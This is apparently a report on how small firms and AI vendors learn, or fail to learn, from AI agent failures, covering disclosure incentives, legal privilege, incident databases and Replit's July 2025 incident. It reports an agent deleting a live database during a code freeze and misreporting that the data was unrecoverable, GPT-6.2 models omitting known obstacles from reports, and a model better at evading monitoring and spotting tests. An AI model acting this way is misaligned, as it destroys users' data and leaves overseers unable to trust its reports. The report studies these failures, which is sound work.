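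Bad results had the clearest effect. A farmer typically had a 13% chance of starting or stopping fertiliser use between plantings. That chance rose by 59 percentage points when the share of bad news, meaning worse-than-expected results among contacts who had made the same choice as him, was one standard deviation higher. When contacts did surprisingly well with a different amount of fertiliser, beginners moved towards that amount, but experienced growers showed no sign of reacting. Farmers also responded more to results on experienced growers' plots than to those on beginners' plots. As a check, Conley and Udry applied the same method to maize and cassava, which everyone already knew how to grow, and found no learning.

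The sample is small, with 107 changes in fertiliser use by 47 farmers, and the farmers chose their own contacts. The result also may not generalise. Conley and Udry mention an experiment in western Kenya in which information from neighbours and from farmers' own experience played very little part in decisions about fertiliser.

Still, the Ghanaian study shows who did not pass on know-how. The exporters who bought the fruit had a reason to want it well grown, but no farmer named an exporter when the researchers asked where they got their information. Government advisers had spoken to about a third of the farmers, but they recommended more than ten times as much fertiliser as the growers used on average, and almost nobody followed the recommendation. The villagers also thought it improper gossip to discuss a third person's farming, so a lesson could easily go no further than the first person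 who heard it.

The beginners in Ghana learned from veterans, while the Colombian firms did not benefit from having an expert in the group, possibly because the lessons were of different kinds. A farmer can copy the amount of fertiliser per plant after a short talk, but a budgeting system takes months to build and has to fit the firm. Lessons about AI agents include both kinds. Advice to require approval before an agent deletes anything is easy to copy, and the owner of the heating company could follow it the same afternoon if her product has the setting. Working out which of the agent's forty weekly bookings to check is more like building a budgeting system, because it takes longer and depends on her firm.

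### Agents sold as a service

The heating company will probably ask its accountant about agents, as most of the small businesses in the Enterprise Nation survey would. An accountant with 200 clients looks like one of Attewell's mediating institutions. But the service bureau learned about rare errors because they happened on its own machines. The accountant hears about an agent's mistake only if the client mentions it or it shows up in the books, as an invoice for £18,000 would but a customer list sent to a stranger wouldn't.

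The vendor is in a better position to learn. Attewell's account predicts that small firms will get their agents as a service, and that the vendor will see failures that are rare for any one customer and build the remedies into the product. The customer may then be protected from these failures without understanding them. For many purposes this is a good arrangement, as it was for the clerk with the time sheets, who got a correct payroll without needing to know why it was correct.

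An agent requires more know-how from its user than a service bureau did. The bureau's own staff ran the job, whereas the heating company decides which inbox the agent can read, what it may send and who checks its work. The vendor can't fully supply the know-how for those decisions, just as the makers of the generic software couldn't supply what the clothing maker knew about returns. In Attewell's history, a firm that didn't know how to run a computer usually held off buying one, and the delay gave it some protection. But an owner can now switch on an agent in her accounting software in a few minutes, long before she could recognise its mistakes.

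Researchers could check whether Attewell's account holds for agents by asking small firms that have used a rented agent for a year what it can delete, whom it can email and how they would find out if it did either by mistake. If the account holds, the owners will have had few of the accidents that a vendor can prevent, but they will answer hardly better than owners who have never used an agent.

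## Why do firms keep failures to themselves, and how does this mislead others?

The mail-order company in the earlier example may have been right, from its own point of view, to file away the account of its 1,100 deleted records. If it published the account, it would bear the whole burden, and most of the benefit would go to firms it has never heard of.

Let *b* be what the company gains by publishing, such as goodwill from customers who value honesty. Let *c* be what it loses through staff time, embarrassment, help to competitors and a higher risk of lawsuits, and let *G* be the gain to all other firms. The company has reason to publish only if

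*b* > *c*

but publishing does more good than harm overall if

*b* + *G* > *c*

Publishing an account of a failure can hurt a company even when other firms gain far more than it loses. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the account takes £2,000 of staff time and drives away £5,000 of business. It also raises the chance of a £500,000 lawsuit by two percentage points, which costs £10,000 on average. The company gains £3,000 in goodwill, so it ends up £14,000 worse off. If 1,000 other firms each avoid £100 of damage by reading the account, they gain £100,000 in total. They could cover the company's loss for £14 each, but nobody collects the money, and a firm can't tell what the account is worth before reading it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal protection for companies that disclose. This would help, but even if it removed the added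 lawsuit risk entirely, the company in this example would still lose £4,000.

In a 2026 survey by HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, 85% of respondents supported mandatory breach disclosure, but 53% admitted withholding breach reports because they feared a backlash. These positions could be consistent, though HiddenLayer calls them hypocrisy. A company that discloses alone risks a backlash and gets little in return, whereas under a rule that binds everyone it also learns from other companies' disclosures.

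People inside a company face a similar choice. ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Breaches Go Unreported as AI-Driven Threats Surge, 2025 Report Finds* (2025) describes a survey in which 48% of cybersecurity leaders had withheld material breaches from their own boards, mainly because they feared punishment or damage to reputation and finances. Both surveys came from security vendors, this one from VikingCloud, and cover breaches rather than accidents, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

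### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the SEC filings that the companies involved had made before and after. Companies reported the incident in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company mentioned neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Where the filings did cover the type of risk, companies usually left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk.

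Companies that only deployed the AI system had warned of the type of risk in advance in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that provided the system. This is unfortunate for late adopters, because nearly all of them are deployers and would learn most from other deployers.

These figures don't mean that companies hid 98% of incidents. Companies write filings for investors, so a very large one may reasonably leave out an incident too small to affect its value. It may also have explained the incident elsewhere. But incident databases rely on press coverage, so most of these 1,901 incidents were probably public already. A company has more to lose by describing a failure that outsiders haven't noticed.

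### The risk of writing things down

In 2018, Sean McGregor began work on what became the AI Incident Database, hoping that companies would contribute records of their own failures. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains why he thinks they mostly haven't. People who sue for damages have to show that they suffered harm, and a company that keeps careful records of the harm its AI has done may be creating evidence for them. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask for any honest account of what went wrong and why, so the companies that understand AI failures best have good reason not to write them down.

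McGregor thinks this risk is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. He notes that courts are starting to treat software as a product that can be defective, and plaintiffs are bringing more such cases against OpenAI.

Companies still keep complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models. McGregor calls these "incident analogues" because they partly serve as incident records without mentioning harm. For example, the ticket that the mail-order company's engineer closed with "restored from backup, perms fixed" records the fix but doesn't mention the 1,100 customers.

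McGregor advises companies to collect information about incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn it into engineering requirements, in a way that doesn't add to their liability. The mail-order company's lawyers might produce a rule that no agent may delete more than twenty records without a person's approval. This would probably prevent a repeat, at least until an engineer who never heard about the deletions removes the rule because it slows things down. But the information stays inside the company, so it doesn't help the letting agency's manager. McGregor would like companies to share much more, and offers this remedy as something they can do under current law.

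### What lawyers did to breach investigations

McGregor bases his argument on experience and conversations with the database's users, not on a study of companies. Cybersecurity offers a partial test of the argument, because companies there have dealt with lawsuits over their failures for longer.

After a data breach, an American company often has its lawyers hire the technical investigators. The lawyers hope the findings will be covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, or by a related protection for documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. This doesn't always work. *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* (Milch, 2021) describes the case of Guo Wengui, a Chinese exile whose personal information appeared on the internet after hackers broke into the systems of Clark Hill, the law firm he had hired to help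 him seek asylum. Guo sued and demanded the investigator's report, but Clark Hill claimed privilege and refused. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) lists the case among several in which federal courts have narrowed the protection for such reports. Other rulings still support it, according to Legal 500's *Data Protection and Cybersecurity*, so a company can't be sure in advance whether its report will be protected.

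Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* to find out how this uncertainty affects investigations. They held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes between 2020 and 2022. They took notes instead of recording, because early discussions suggested that recording would make people uncomfortable or unwilling to take part, and later asked participants to check a summary of the findings.

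None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Lawyers were also wary of written recommendations. One explained that if a report lists nine improvements and the client makes only three, the other six could come up in court after the next breach.

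The interviews suggest that less information becomes public when courts make companies hand over reports. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of his cases produced a written report before a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, and that at most a quarter did afterwards.

The investigators' findings then spread mostly by word of mouth. Several investigators said that lawyers made mistakes when passing on technical advice. One pointed out that a company needs a written list to block or allow 7,000 internet addresses, and that whoever hears the advice today may have left by tomorrow. Business partners whose data or services were affected usually got short factual updates, often by phone, and insurers almost never received anything in writing.

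The lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's defences had been good. Several said they would be unlikely to ask for one if security had been extremely poor or a lawsuit was likely. As a result, companies document embarrassing failures least, although others could probably learn the most from them.

These interviews can't establish how common each practice is, because Schwarcz and colleagues chose people known for handling breaches and did not speak to companies' in-house lawyers. But the lawyers they interviewed were describing their own routine, which was close to what McGregor says about AI companies.

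It is less clear whether the routine makes sense. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and that few of the lawsuits reach discovery. They suspect that some specialist law firms overstate the danger to protect their own business. Law firms that get most of their cases from insurers were the keenest to avoid reports, even though they typically handle relatively small incidents that are unlikely to end in expensive litigation. A small company that has a breach may therefore get no written explanation because its lawyers are guarding against an unlikely lawsuit.

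The danger has grown, however. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* reports a dramatic increase in lawsuits over data breaches since 2020 and suggests that the reason may be a California law that lets victims claim $100 to $750 each. At those rates, a leak affecting 10,000 Californians could cost $1 million to $7.5 million. Greenberg Traurig is a law firm with an interest in the subject, but those amounts would worry most companies even if a lawsuit were improbable. In *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, republished in January 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster still advises companies to make privilege a priority from the start.

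The comparison with AI is closest when someone exploits a weakness. If someone uses prompt injection to get a heating company's agent to email out customers' invoices, the company has had a data breach and would probably call the same kind of lawyer. If the agent double-books every engineer for a week, the company is more likely to call its vendor. Fear of lawsuits explains less of its silence in that case, and it may have no reason to tell anyone else.

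Contracts can also keep failures private. An article in the National Law Review advises business customers to sign contracts that prohibit AI vendors from disclosing customer data. It also recommends treating records of staff use, such as session times and lengths, as confidential, because they can reveal a company's plans and vulnerabilities. This is sensible for the customer, but an investigator would need some of the same records to explain a failure. A vendor that signed such a clause could presumably still fix its product, but would have to be careful about telling other customers what had gone wrong. The article doesn't show how many signed contracts contain such terms.

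### Engineers who helped their rivals

Some firms share valuable knowledge even with competitors, as American steel minimills did in the 1980s. These mills melt scrap and turn it into products such as rods and bars. In research first published in 1987, the economist Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at eleven minimill firms: the four largest, six others chosen at random, and Quanex, which he added because people in the industry had told him it was an exception. All except Quanex said they routinely traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors (von Hippel, 1988, *Cooperation Between Rivals*). An engineer with a problem would phone someone he knew at another firm. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers for free or sent people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

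Von Hippel explains this with a small model. Suppose two firms each know one useful thing that the other doesn't. Each piece of know-how is worth *R* to a firm even if the other firm has it too, and an extra Δ*R* if the other firm doesn't. If they trade, each ends up with two pieces worth 2*R* in total. If neither tells the other anything, each has *R* + Δ*R*. Trading is therefore better for both if

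*R* > Δ*R*

For example, if *R* is £10,000 and Δ*R* is £3,000, each firm gets £20,000 if they trade and £13,000 if neither shares. A firm could get £23,000 by taking the other's know-how and giving nothing back, leaving the other with £10,000, but only until the other firm stopped sharing. The minimills traded with people who had know-how to offer in return. "How much is exchanged depends on what the other guy knows," said someone at Bayou Steel.

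The condition often holds because a competent engineer could work out most know-how independently, given some time and money, so keeping it secret brings only a small advantage. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they usually shared freely, stopped when their firms were competing for an important government contract, and started again once someone had won it.

Von Hippel couldn't check what the managers told him about their trading, and he found industries where it seemed rare or absent. Still, his model suggests that many lessons about AI agents should be easy to trade. The mail-order company gains little from being the only one in its industry to know that an agent shouldn't delete records without approval. Von Hippel also says competitors may do well to share knowledge of safety hazards, such as dioxin in the chemical industry.

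His model leaves out lawsuits, which hardly mattered for tips about making steel. If admitting a failure adds an expected legal cost *L*, the condition becomes *R* > Δ*R* + *L*. *L* depends on how people share the lesson. A phone call between two engineers who trust each other leaves much less for a plaintiff to find than an article on a company blog. Some lessons about agents probably spread this way, but only among the people who trade know-how, and researchers who look only at documents will miss them.

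Small firms seem to have more to offer similar firms than to offer such a circle. An engineer at a bank would learn almost nothing from the manager of the letting agency, which has one agent and 300 tenants. But the manager might know that the product mishandles joint tenancies, which would be useful to another letting agency that uses it. If that agency is in a different city, the two don't compete, so Δ*R* is close to zero. Von Hippel found that electric and gas utilities serving different regions shared know-how extensively. Small local firms may therefore have better conditions for trading than the minimills did. But they often have nothing to trade, because a firm that never finds out why its agent failed has no lesson to pass on. Their owners may also not know anyone else who uses the same product.

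### What outsiders conclude from the successes

Silence about failures can also make risky practices look better than they are. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Jerker Denrell (2003) argued that people who learn by observing existing firms see mostly survivors, and that books and the business press make this worse by concentrating on successful firms. A risky practice that has no effect on average performance can then appear to improve it.

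In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell got the idea at a seminar about people who had started several companies. The speaker said these entrepreneurs were unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that others doubted. Denrell thought a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

Hidden failures can make a risky approach look better than it is. Suppose 100 firms deploy AI agents cautiously, with a person approving every deletion and payment, and each gains 10. Another 100 deploy them boldly, with no approvals. Half gain 40 because their agents work faster, and the other half lose 20 when something goes wrong. The bold firms also gain 10 each on average, so neither approach is better on average. But if the 50 failures stay hidden, outsiders see gains of 40 at every bold firm they know about and conclude that deploying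 agents without approvals brings four times the gain.

The illusion shrinks only gradually as more failures become public:

| Share of the bold firms' failures that become public | Average gain of the bold firms that outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| 25% | 28 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 75% | about 14 |
| All | 10 |

Even when half the failures are public, bold firms appear to do twice as well as cautious ones. Hidden failures don't correct this impression, however severe they are. If the unlucky firms lost 60 instead of 20, bold firms would lose 10 on average, but outsiders who saw only the successes would still see a gain of 40.

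Small firms also face more risk than large ones, even when the averages are equal. A large company with twenty separate deployments can expect some good results to offset the bad ones. The letting agency has only one deployment, so it would either gain 40 or lose 20, and the loss might be enough to close it.

Denrell was mostly concerned with failures that disappear because firms close or change course. With AI agents, the firm usually survives and says nothing, but outsiders are misled in much the same way. The published record leans towards success, as Lorica's review did. Nobody has measured how much this makes bold deployments look better than cautious ones. Measuring it would require knowing how the unsuccessful firms had set up their agents.

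Some failures become public, such as Replit's deletion of a customer's database, and anyone who reads about that one has a reason to be careful with permissions. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that the public cases are mostly the dramatic ones, and that nobody collects the subtler failures that companies regularly discover internally. A late adopter may therefore guard against an agent that deletes a whole database but not against one that merges a few customers' records by mistake each week.

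The claim that 95% of AI projects fail doesn't correct this bias, because it counts cautious and bold projects together. The letting agency's manager could believe it and still go ahead with the approvals turned off, because the firms she had read about did so and prospered.

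## What do AI vendors pass on to later customers?

An AI vendor can learn from failures that any one customer rarely sees, as the service bureaus could with payroll errors. A mistake that the heating company would encounter once in 50 years would occur about twice a week across 5,000 such companies, and the vendor could fix it once for all of them.

Vendors can also test on a scale that small firms can't. OpenAI compared two of its models in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the other model.

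How much of this knowledge reaches a customer depends on how the vendor passes it on. A vendor can change the product or its default settings, and the customer benefits without hearing about the failure. It can write documentation and warnings, which someone has to read. It can issue a security advisory, which describes a particular weakness and how to fix it. Or it can send its own staff to work inside the customer's firm, which is expensive.

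### The deleted database at Replit

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr's account of the incident, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. The agent still had access to the live data, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Afterwards the agent wrote that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it, Fortune (2025) reported.

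Professional developers normally keep one database for experiments (development) and another for real data (production). Replit used a single database for both. SaaStr's team had never imagined this, so they thought their experiments couldn't affect their live records.

The failure became public because Lemkin had a following and was describing his experiment on social media as it went along. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied in public that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The AI Incident Database has an entry for it dated 18 July. If a small business with no followers had had the same problem, it might have got an apology from customer support, and nobody else would have heard about it.

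According to SaaStr, Masad announced within 72 hours that Replit would separate the two databases automatically. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and gave the agent access to their documentation, which it had lacked. The company began work on a planning mode, in which a customer can discuss changes with the agent without letting it make any. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit would carry out a postmortem, according to CPO Magazine.

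### What Replit's other customers received

Replit first offered the separate databases as a test version for new apps and planned to extend them to everyone, according to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, a summary of the company's announcement. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. If a customer asks it to remove a column from a table, it does so in the development copy. When she publishes the new version, Replit flags any change that could delete live data, lets her try it on a copy, and applies it only after she approves.

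A florist who builds an order form on Replit today gets all of this even if she has never heard of Lemkin. She only needs to know what a production database is when the approval screen appears.

Replit took longer to separate the databases of older apps. When a customer copied an app, the copy used to keep the original's database connection, so both apps and their published versions ran on the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss. Its documentation has instructions for customers whose apps stopped working as a result.

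The protection also has a limit that a beginner could easily miss. Some customers connect another company's database, and their app may use it instead of Replit's. What the agent can do to that database presumably depends on the access the customer granted. To find out which database her app uses, the florist has to compare two connection settings or ask the agent to check, so she still needs some know-how.

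Other customers found the protection a nuisance. In a Replit forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user who accepted the reasons for the change called it "honestly a little annoying" and asked how to go back. One reply suggested pointing the live app at the development database, the arrangement that led to Lemkin's data loss. In another thread, *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a user complained that Replit had released the tools with "no real understanding of why or how to use them". These few posts show that customers could undo the separation, but not how many did.

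Lemkin drew a different lesson, telling Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it reported that the data was lost. Replit can give its agent better information about backups, but it can't make its customers get into the habit of doubting what an agent reports.

### Did other vendors make the same change?

Soon after the incident, SaaStr wrote that other vibe coding products, including Lovable and Cursor, still had fundamental security and reliability problems, and that none could enforce a true code freeze. That was one customer's opinion, and these products have changed a lot since. Nobody seems to have counted how many now keep agents away from live data by default.

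OpenAI has tackled the same danger in another way. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes a model for Codex, the company's coding agent. (A system card is a vendor's report on a model's tests and known risks.) OpenAI trained the model to avoid destroying data, because a simple request such as "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous command.

Replit hosts its customers' databases, so it can lock its agent out of them. But Codex often works with files and tools that belong to the customer, which OpenAI can't reconfigure from outside. Training should make wrongful deletions rarer, but an agent that still has permission to delete data can do so. A firm that moves from Replit to another coding agent therefore shouldn't assume that its live data is off limits to the new agent.

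It is a little embarrassing that Replit had to learn to separate the two databases. As the user who complained about the new tools pointed out, this is second nature to people who work in software. The practice was already decades old when Replit sold database tools to people who had never heard of it.

### The fix that stayed in Codex

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding work and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use. In two of OpenAI's tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an overview that refers to "known obstacles", so the models had detected the obstacles they failed to mention.

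For a small firm, an omission like this can be worse than a crash. Suppose the letting agency's manager asks an AI agent to send rent reminders to all 300 tenants, but the file for a 40-flat building is missing. The agent writes to the other 260 tenants and reports that it has sent the reminders. The manager finds out weeks later, when 40 rents are late and the tenants say nobody reminded them.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions the company added to Codex substantially reduced the omissions. But OpenAI released the models at the same time in Codex, in ChatGPT Work, and through its API, which other companies use to build the models into their own products.

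A firm that uses the models through the API does not automatically get the same protection. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that an agent includes a model, which plans the work, and a harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The harness can also stop and wait for a person's approval. Codex is a harness, so the instructions OpenAI adds to it don't carry over when the same model runs in a property management program. There, the model follows the instructions written by the program's maker. OpenAI could easily use similar instructions in ChatGPT Work, its own product, but it reported the improvement for Codex.

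| Where a vendor makes a fix | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| In the model | Users of every product that runs on the new version |
| In the harness | Users of that one product |
| In a database or other service the vendor hosts | Customers who keep their data there |
| In a guide or a warning | People who read it and act |

New models reach other companies' products quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it published a testimonial in which Cognition said it was putting the model into the harness of its agent, Devin, on launch day. A safeguard in another company's harness has no equally fast way to reach Devin. Cognition would have to learn of the problem that the safeguard addresses and write its own instructions.

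More small firms will probably encounter Sol, the cheaper model, than Astra. Sol costs developers $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that it reads, compared with $8 for Astra, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). A company that adds an agent to a £30-a-month booking program has an obvious reason to choose Sol, and its customers may never learn which model they are using.

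OpenAI's guide to instructing GPT-6.2 tells these developers that Astra writes more concisely by default and suggests that they reconsider old instructions to "be concise", according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. A developer who kept the old instruction might get reports so short that they omit obstacles such as missing files, though that is a guess. The letting agency's manager depends on a developer she has never met having read the guide.

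Some protection applies across products that use the same model. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra with tools for signs that the model is acting against what people want. If the company does the same for GPT-6.2, the monitoring also covers the letting agency, though it may not react to something as minor as forty missing reminders. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading one kind of monitoring in some tests, and that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. He expects test results to become more misleading over time. Fewer omissions in testing might therefore overstate the improvement in ordinary work.

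### Warnings, advisories and visiting engineers

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the unflattering result, because many vendors of agents publish very little about safety. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in early 2026, covers 30 prominent agents. The researchers found no results from the vendor's own safety tests for 25 of them and no information about tests by outsiders for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself. A vendor may test carefully and keep the results private, so these counts measure what customers can read rather than how safe the products are.

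Small business owners are also unlikely to read a system card. The GPT-6.2 card has long sections on biological weapons and self-improving AI, and the part about unreported obstacles is one heading among dozens. Commentators such as Mowshowitz summarize these documents, but they write for people who already follow AI closely.

Security advisories are better organised. Software companies have long published known weaknesses in a shared public catalogue that programs can check automatically. Replit compares every new entry with the components its customers' apps use, according to Plushcap (2026), another summary of the company's posts. It can then email the customer a link that lets her apply the repair and republish her app in two clicks, with little know-how. But the emails and the automatic repairs are both off by default. A florist who doesn't know about the setting has to think to look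 in Replit's "Security Center", which she has no particular reason to do.

Advisories also cover only some kinds of failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems. Of these, 199 are responsible disclosures, in which someone reports a weakness so that the vendor can fix it. Only two of those involved harm. Another 92 records concern failures with no attacker, like the deletion at Replit, and 87 of those involved harm.

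These figures suggest that the best-organised channel for warnings mostly covers what an attacker could do. If an agent double-books every engineer in January, there may be no software weakness to list, because the agent had permission to make bookings and made them badly. The figures don't show that accidents are more common or more dangerous than attacks, since people disclose weaknesses in the hope of preventing harm, while an accident that harms nobody rarely becomes public.

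Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap in InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every case depends on an attacker, so a vendor that relied on InjecAgent alone would not find out whether its agent deletes things unprompted.

Vendor staff who work inside a customer's firm can deal with ordinary accidents, because they see the customer's records, permissions and habits. Microsoft and Commonwealth Bank spent years building the bank's customer service system together. Small firms can't expect this kind of help. Suppose an engineer costs a vendor £150,000 a year, or about £680 per working day, and the heating company pays £40 a month for its agent. One day's visit would cost more than the £480 the vendor earns from that customer in a year.

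What the engineers learn at a bank can still reach the heating company if the vendor builds it into the product. But they learn mostly about banks, and a bank would probably not pay them to work out what an agent should do when a boiler loses pressure on a Sunday and the only heating engineer on call is unavailable.

### What vendors don't tell and can't see

Vendors have good reason to publicise what works. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included six testimonials, Cognition's among them, and described customers using the model to find discrepancies in financial statements and make better presentations. This isn't dishonest, but a small firm that learns about agents mainly from vendors will hear a lot about gains and little about how other customers set their permissions.

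A vendor also has more to gain from fixing a fault than from explaining it. If Replit locks its agent out of live databases, it keeps customers who might otherwise leave. If it publishes a detailed warning about agents and live databases, some of the benefit goes to customers of Cursor and Lovable, and some readers will conclude that Replit is more dangerous than its competitors. A vendor would therefore rather fix a fault quietly, which helps its own customers but not other vendors'. It may even fail to warn its own customers about a danger it knows of, as the maker of the Three Mile Island reactor did before the accident there in 1979.

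Vendors never learn of many failures. Even in professionally run AI cloud services, people had to report 38.3% of the incidents (Yan and colleagues, 2025, cited by Sidhu and colleagues). A cloud service that stops responding is presumably easier to detect than an agent that books the wrong day.

Vendors with thousands of customers still rely partly on complaints to learn about failures. If an agent fails in the same way at 5,000 heating companies and each owner blames her own instructions, the vendor hears nothing and assumes they are all satisfied. Small firms may be especially unlikely to report failures, because an owner who can't tell why the agent failed doesn't know whether the failure is worth reporting.

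A complaint may not reach the right company, either. Sidhu and colleagues write that signs of an AI incident can be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and the developers who build on a model, so none of them sees everything. The letting agency's manager would complain to the maker of her property software. Unless that company passes the complaint on, OpenAI may never hear about the forty reminders. Closer monitoring would help, but it would mean recording more of what customers do, which Sidhu and colleagues note raises privacy concerns.

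Some faults exist only in the customer's own setup. A vendor can see that an agent sent an invoice to a certain address, but not that the address belongs to a customer's former husband. It can see that the agent has permission to delete records, but not that the only backup is on a laptop in the office. Replit didn't have this problem in Lemkin's case because the dangerous setup was its own.

### Is a safe default better than a bulletin?

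The obvious reply to all these complaints is that a small firm doesn't need to be told about past failures if its product can't delete its records by accident.

Suppose a vendor with 10,000 small customers discovers that its agent sometimes deletes records in bulk, and emails them all a warning. If 40% open it, half of those realise that it applies to them, and half of those change the setting, the warning protects 1,000 firms. If the vendor instead makes the agent ask for approval before any bulk deletion, it protects all 10,000 at once. Even if a third find the question annoying and turn it off, about 6,700 are still protected, more than six times as many as with the email.

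Bad defaults are dangerous because they reach later customers as easily as good ones. Before July 2025, Replit built its apps with one database for everything, and the florist would have received that setup automatically, as she now receives the safer one. Vendors also choose defaults with sales in mind, and an agent that keeps asking for approval seems less capable in a demonstration than one that works without asking.

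Defaults work best against failures that are the same for every customer, such as bulk deletion, which almost no firm wants an agent to do unasked. They are less useful where the right answer depends on the business. A vendor could make its agent hold every invoice above £1,000 for approval. That would stop the £18,000 error at the heating company, but it would also delay nearly every invoice at a building firm.

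Unlike the default, the email teaches owners about the danger. In the example, 2,000 owners understood it, though only half of them acted, and they could recognise it in the next product they buy. A vendor could get some of both effects by explaining the default when a customer tries to switch it off. One sentence would be enough to say that an agent with this permission once deleted a company's live records. The owner might still switch the default off, but she would know what to back up first.

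## Can a small firm learn from AI incident databases?

A small firm can learn about AI agent failures without waiting for a warning from its vendor. Several groups collect public accounts of AI failures, and anyone can search them online. A record is most useful to a small firm if it gives the cause of the failure and a way to prevent it.

### How the databases get their records

The AI Incident Database draws on news articles, court filings and other public documents. Its editors follow the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). They accept a case if they can identify a specific event, some harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and an AI system without which the outcome would probably have been different. They group all reports of an event under one numbered incident and write a description of about 500 characters. They also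 tag who built the system, who used it, whom it harmed and which products were involved. The guide doesn't require entries to include a technical cause or a preventive step.

Researchers have later added causes to the records of some incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that their main scheme covered 188 of the database's roughly 750 incidents by 2024. Editors see only public information, which often leaves out the technical details.

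The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, or about 11 a week, and the last of them was number 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). It depends heavily on its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, whom it credits with submitting 902 incidents, compared with 156 for all anonymous contributors combined.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label these same incidents by type of risk, severity and other features. It covers 1,600 of them, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Its labels for cause are very general, giving the stage of the AI system's life at which the harm arose and whether someone intended it. The severity ratings are also rough. In a pilot study described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of ten incidents, and their agreement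 was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the experts' later consensus ratings at least as well as the two experts had matched each other.

The OECD's monitor is much larger because software collects its entries. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models identify events in which AI caused harm ("incidents") or plausibly could ("hazards"). Another model then writes a title, a summary and labels from the top three articles. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 14,557 incidents and hazards in late April 2026 and about 17,048 by mid-September, an increase of roughly 17 a day. Some entries describe no failure, such as one labelled an incident in April about an AI system at a Korean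 securities firm that had blocked fraud.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository that people maintain by hand. It has more than 1,000 entries, according to beSpacific's undated *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. Users can filter the entries by industry and technology, but only premium members can filter by impact.

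All four collections depend on public reports, mostly from the press. Atherton and McGregor warn that their database probably gives too much space to prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and too little to harms inside private organisations or in ordinary administration. Mistakes in an accountancy firm's inbox would fall into the second group. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, around half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, so anyone looking for lessons about agents has to sort through many deepfake cases.

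Press coverage also makes trends hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reported in Time that incident reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, and neither measures how often AI systems fail.

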